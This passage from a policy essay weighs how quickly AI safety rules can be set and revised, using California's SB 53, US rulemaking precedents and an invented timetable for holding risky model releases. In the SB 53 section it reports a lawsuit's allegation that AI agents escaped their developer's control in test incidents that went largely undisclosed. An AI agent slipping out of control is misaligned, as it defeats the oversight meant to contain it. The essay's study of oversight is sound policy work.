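| Every new model solves over 20% of the tasks | Still applies | Blocks them all, however good their safeguards |
| Attackers let models reason for days | The developer has to consider this | Ten short attempts may miss the danger |
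| A model becomes dangerous in biology | Still applies | Requires no biology test |

The principle still applies after all four changes, but a developer can't tell in advance whether it has complied. OpenAI judged the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra sufficient without giving a number, and a court would have no obvious way to decide whether that judgment was right. Under the detailed rule, a developer knows whether it has complied as soon as the test ends, and a judge only has to check the score.

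Judges applying a vague standard often look at what other companies do. The legal publication Lawfare makes this point about the words "reasonable measures" in another California AI law. If most companies take the same precautions, it is hard to persuade a judge that the law requires more, so companies have little reason to exceed them. Guidance from the responsible agency could set a higher standard.

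A mixed approach works better, with broad duties in the statute and specific tests listed by the regulator. The statute could require developers to find out, using the tools and computing power of a well-funded attacker, whether a model could substantially help with a severe cyber or biological attack. If it could, they would have to hold the model back until its safeguards met the level the regulator had set for that ability. The regulator would publish a list of tests that satisfy the first duty, and developers could use another test if they showed that it was at least as demanding. When a test became too easy, officials would replace it without changing the duty. Each test should drop off the list after a year unless the regulator renews it, so that developers cannot keep relying on a useless one.

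Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers comply, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. They list seven assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers' incentives differ from the public's, that regulators lack expertise, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

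The last assumption looks weaker after 2026 for small companies, which can't negotiate with the White House over what a rule means. The other assumptions also conflict somewhat, because if regulators know little and developers gain from understating a risk, developers will in practice decide what "acceptably low" means. Principles without a capable regulator may therefore be little better than the voluntary policies they replace, which is why Schuett and his co-authors want governments to build up expertise urgently.

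### Seven ways to save time

Legislators and agencies can speed up a rule in several ways. Each shortens a different stage, so a method that helps with one rule may do nothing for another.

| Method | What it shortens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statute sets the duty, agency sets the numbers | The debate over the rule's purpose, and later updates | Legislators have to settle the hardest question themselves |
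| Interim final rule | The time before a rule takes effect | Companies have to obey mistakes that nobody had a chance to point out |
| Statutory deadline | Drafting and internal review | Thinner evidence, and delays to the agency's other work |
| Emergency order that expires | The whole process, for one model or a short period | Officials act on weak evidence and may want to keep the power |
| Standing expert panel | The search for evidence before a proposal | Members may have conflicts of interest, and politicians may control appointments |
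| Adopting a published technical standard | The drafting of technical details | Industry often writes much of the standard, and old editions stay in force |
| Scheduled review or expiry | The wait before a revision starts | Repeated lobbying and less certainty for companies |

#### Letting an agency set the numbers

The US phased down climate-warming refrigerants quickly because Congress had set the targets itself. For AI, it may also be useful to do the reverse and fix a duty while leaving the numbers adjustable.

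Under California's SB 53, only the Legislature can change definitions such as "frontier model", although the state's Department of Technology must reassess them by 2027 and every year afterwards, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a doubling of training efficiency about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in January 2027 could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations in September 2025 with about half as many. If the department recommended a lower computing threshold that month, an ordinary bill to adopt it would normally take effect in January 2028, when about 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be enough.

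The EU allows faster changes because the Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

#### Acting first and consulting afterwards

An interim final rule saves the most time, but US courts may reject the agency's reason for skipping comments. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO study that found agencies issued about a third of their rules without prior notice. Most such rules are uncontroversial, but powerful companies want to fight the ones that matter here.

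Courts have accepted security as "good cause" for issuing rules without public comment. In 2003, well over a year after the attacks of 11 September, US transport agencies skipped comment on rules that let them revoke the licences of pilots they considered security risks. An appeals court upheld that decision. In the 1970s, courts also accepted that announcing some fuel-price measures in advance would distort the market before the measures took effect. A similar argument might work for open weights. If the government announced in May that publishing weights would require a review from July, developers would have a reason to publish in June.

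Courts are less willing to let agencies skip public comment when the urgency looks weak. In 2012 an appeals court struck down an interim rule that let a manufacturer pay a penalty and keep selling truck engines that broke pollution limits, because the company's commercial difficulties were not an emergency. In 2022 a judge struck down the federal mask requirement for public transport, partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment.

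Workplace safety provides one of the few counts of how often rules issued without public comment fail in court. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without first taking comments if workers face "grave danger". A federal appeals court noted in November 2021 that OSHA had issued only ten in fifty years. Opponents had challenged six of them, and one of the six had survived. The court was considering a challenge to OSHA's rule on Covid vaccination and testing at large employers, which the Supreme Court blocked two months later.

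Six cases from one agency can't give a reliable rate for other agencies, and opponents tend to sue over the weakest rules. OSHA also had to prove grave danger, which is harder than showing good cause. But the record is poor enough that an agency should not rely entirely on an emergency rule. Suppose an interim rule takes three months, a full rule takes 24, and a court strikes down the interim rule in month 12. An agency that started both on the first day would finish the full rule in month 24, while one that waited for the court's decision to start the full rule would finish it in month 36.

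An agency that skips public comment must still follow other procedures. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House must approve most requests for the same information from ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list total 268 days when the final 60-day White House review is included. Agencies can do part of this during the rulemaking, but a regulator might have to repeat the process each time it changes its tests, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from it.

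#### Deadlines with a default

OSHA has finished standards faster when Congress set a deadline, though agencies often miss deadlines. A deadline works better if missing it has an automatic consequence. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and banned the worst wastes from landfill if the standards weren't ready by set dates. The EPA signed the last group of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the final deadline.

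Congress could write simple default rules into the statute, such as a 30-day review for every covered AI model, and let the department replace them with better ones. The defaults should be workable but a little inconvenient for both the department and the developers, so that neither gains much from delay.

#### Expert panels and borrowed standards

A standing panel can advise quickly because its members already know the subject and have dealt with conflicts of interest and security clearances. But it helps only if politicians cannot easily replace members whose advice they dislike. In June 2025 the US health secretary dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Fixed terms and appointments divided among several bodies would give an AI panel more protection.

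Adopting a published standard saves drafting time, but the resulting rule can be hard to correct later. In 1971, OSHA used a temporary power to adopt existing standards without the usual procedure, and took over limits for hundreds of chemicals in workplace air that mostly dated from 1968. By 1989 many were badly outdated, but the power did not cover revisions, so OSHA had to use the slower usual procedure. It tried to set or tighten limits for 376 substances in one rule, which a court threw out in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Many of the old limits still apply.

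Federal rules forbid an agency to adopt new editions of a standard automatically. The agency has to approve each edition, because otherwise the standards body would in effect be making law. Guidance that lists accepted tests and allows equivalent ones partly avoids this problem.

#### Scheduled reviews

A review date requires officials to revisit a rule, but they may not do it on time. US law requires the EPA to review its main air-quality standards every five years, yet 11 years passed between its 1997 and 2008 standards for ozone. An expiry date puts more pressure on officials, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. Expiry dates suit a list of tests better than a duty to report serious incidents, which people will need for as long as there are powerful models. Letting the whole law expire every two years would also give its opponents regular chances to block its renewal.

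### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

All these methods depend on how US courts treat delegated power. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended its deference to agencies' readings of statutes. Mark and Scher explain that judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

Consistency is hard for an AI regulator, which may need to change its definitions every year. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for example to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. So it matters a great deal whether an agency is reinterpreting a word or changing a number that Congress told it to set.

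The law could, for example, replace "highly capable models" with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, "or another threshold that the Secretary sets by rule to cover models that could substantially help cause a catastrophe". It could also limit changes to a factor of ten in any year. Judges could then check a new threshold against the stated purpose and the limit, and the department could change the threshold without returning to Congress. This wording would also help meet the requirement that Congress give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, which the Supreme Court applied again in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme.

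The Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher discuss mainly as a model for keeping dangerous research secret, is also a precedent for much wider delegation. It lets the nuclear regulator set whatever safety standards it considers "necessary or desirable", so the regulator could write rules for reactors that did not exist when Congress passed the law. In 1968 an appeals court called the scheme "virtually unique" in how much it left to the agency.

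Modern courts may not interpret a new law so broadly. In 2023 an appeals court held that even this act did not let the regulator license a private storage site for spent nuclear fuel away from a reactor. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2025 because the challengers had no right to sue, and did not decide whether the act allows such licenses. Congress also had to revise the law despite delegating widely. It passed the first act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954 to let private industry in. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

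### California's first year with SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after the governor signed it, but its content still depended heavily on later decisions by officials and companies.

Ziosi and her co-authors call this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The report lists choices that California faced after passing the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It argues that these early choices will shape the state's policy for years, so officials can make mistakes that are hard to reverse even under a flexible law.

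In February 2026, after the duties had begun, the state still had not released its official system for reporting incidents, and the law did not define "discover", according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery. If software flags strange traffic on 1 May, an engineer looks at it on 20 May, and an audit confirms a break-in on 10 July, the report could be due on 16 May, 4 June or 25 July. A paragraph of official guidance could define the term without new legislation.

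The law sets a high bar for reportable incidents, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out, and guidance could not fix this larger problem. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet that bar, so a law meant to produce evidence about AI risks was badly suited to capturing the year's most informative incident.

The state fell back on much older laws. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the state used a subpoena to obtain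 evidence that routine disclosure had not provided. The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But it is also asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up related profits.

California revised its approach quickly. In September Governor Newsom signed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them. Mandatory registration was to begin in 2029, but nine days after signing the laws he ordered agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In the same order he asked for recommendations by 16 November on changing the state's AI safety laws. A state agency wrote the recommendations in two months with advice from four outside experts.

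The report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and that officials might assign auditors to companies. This roughly follows the path Schuett and his co-authors suggested, from broad principles towards more detailed rules.

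The state would also gain a standby power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The report does not recommend using it immediately. The campaign AI Special Session objects that the danger may become clear too late, and wants a cap now. A standby power saves time because legislators debate it before an emergency, but officials still have to recognise the emergency when it comes.

These changes will not be binding until the Legislature adopts them. California identified problems and proposed changes within a year of the law taking effect, but binding changes will take longer. Federal action could also undo the work. A December 2025 executive order is meant to create a uniform national policy, and SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, has criticised the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

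Carnegie's report takes a broadly favourable view of SB 53. One of its contributors now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser works for OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and says the work was done before them. It also accepts that SB 53 should not be treated as final, and that the state needs better information about serious incidents.

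### A timetable for a release rule

Congress could combine a narrow, temporary power to delay releases with a full consultation on the permanent rule. For example, a law could require developers to notify the Commerce Department 30 days before they release a covered model. If tests showed that the model had a dangerous cyber or biological ability and inadequate safeguards, the department could delay its release for 30 days and extend the delay once by another 30. The department would have to give written reasons, and the developer could challenge the decision directly in federal court.

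California's report suggests useful limits for such a power. Under its proposed shutdown order, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would then investigate what happened and update the state's guidance.

The timetable below is invented. It assumes that Congress waives prior public comment only for the filing procedure, exempts the rule from the Paperwork Reduction Act, and limits each White House review to 45 days.

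| Day | Permanent rule | Temporary power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The department starts drafting and asks for evidence | Notification duty and power to hold models begin |
| 30 | | Interim rule explains how to file, and a 60-day comment period opens |
| 120 | | The department answers the comments and corrects the interim rule |
| 180 | Draft goes to the White House | First public report on every hold |
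| 225 | Proposal published, with 60 days for comments | |
| 285 | Comments close | |
| 360 | | Second public report |
| 420 | Final draft goes to the White House | |
| 465 | Final rule published | |
| 495 | Final rule takes effect | Power ends |
| 730 | | Power ends even if there is no final rule |

Suppose a developer notifies the department on day 100 that it plans to release a model on day 130. On day 125, reviewers find that the model can break into well-defended systems and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The department can hold the model until day 160, or until day 190 if it extends the hold. The developer can release the model sooner if it fixes the safeguards. If it hasn't fixed them when the hold ends, the department needs a judge's order to keep holding the model. If the developer wants to publish the weights, they should stay private until the judge rules, because publishing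 them can't be undone.

The plan takes about 16 months, which is fast compared with the two to four years that seem realistic for a rule like this. It leaves 135 days to answer comments and revise the text. Reading 20,000 comments at ten minutes each would occupy about five full-time staff for that period. If a new model keeps taking the lead every seven weeks, about ten will do so before the permanent rule takes effect, and the temporary power would be the only check on them.

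The timing could also expose the rule to repeal. If the president signed the law on 1 July 2027, the department would publish the final rule on 8 October 2028, and it would take effect on 7 November, the day of the presidential election. Because the rule would be so recent, the Congressional Review Act would let the new Congress repeal it by simple majorities if the new president agreed. The department could reduce this risk by preparing its draft while Congress was still debating the bill.

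### Would the temporary power become permanent?

There is good reason to worry that temporary rules will become permanent. Congress gave 16 sections of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used a temporary power to ban a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. These measures may have deserved to continue, but they were not originally set to do so.

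Temporary powers do sometimes end. The other two sections of the Patriot Act lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. But a temporary power can also fail by ending before anything has replaced it. OSHA issued an emergency Covid standard for healthcare in June 2021, failed to finish a permanent one within six months, and withdrew most of the emergency standard that December. It never completed the permanent one.

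The timetable partly guards against both outcomes. The department cannot extend its own power, and the power is narrow enough that officials who want broader or more durable authority must finish the permanent rule. Congress could judge from public reports on every hold whether the department had used the power well. The time between day 495 and day 730 also allows the permanent rule to run late, or a court to suspend it, without leaving a gap. The law should say that the temporary power continues during such a suspension, because otherwise a developer could escape both sets of rules by suing.

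If the department has not issued a rule by day 730, it loses the power to hold models, but developers should still have to notify it before each release. Officials would then at least know what was coming and could ask a court or Congress to act. A later Congress can always renew the power, but its members would have to do so in a public vote, with two years of evidence on how officials had used it.
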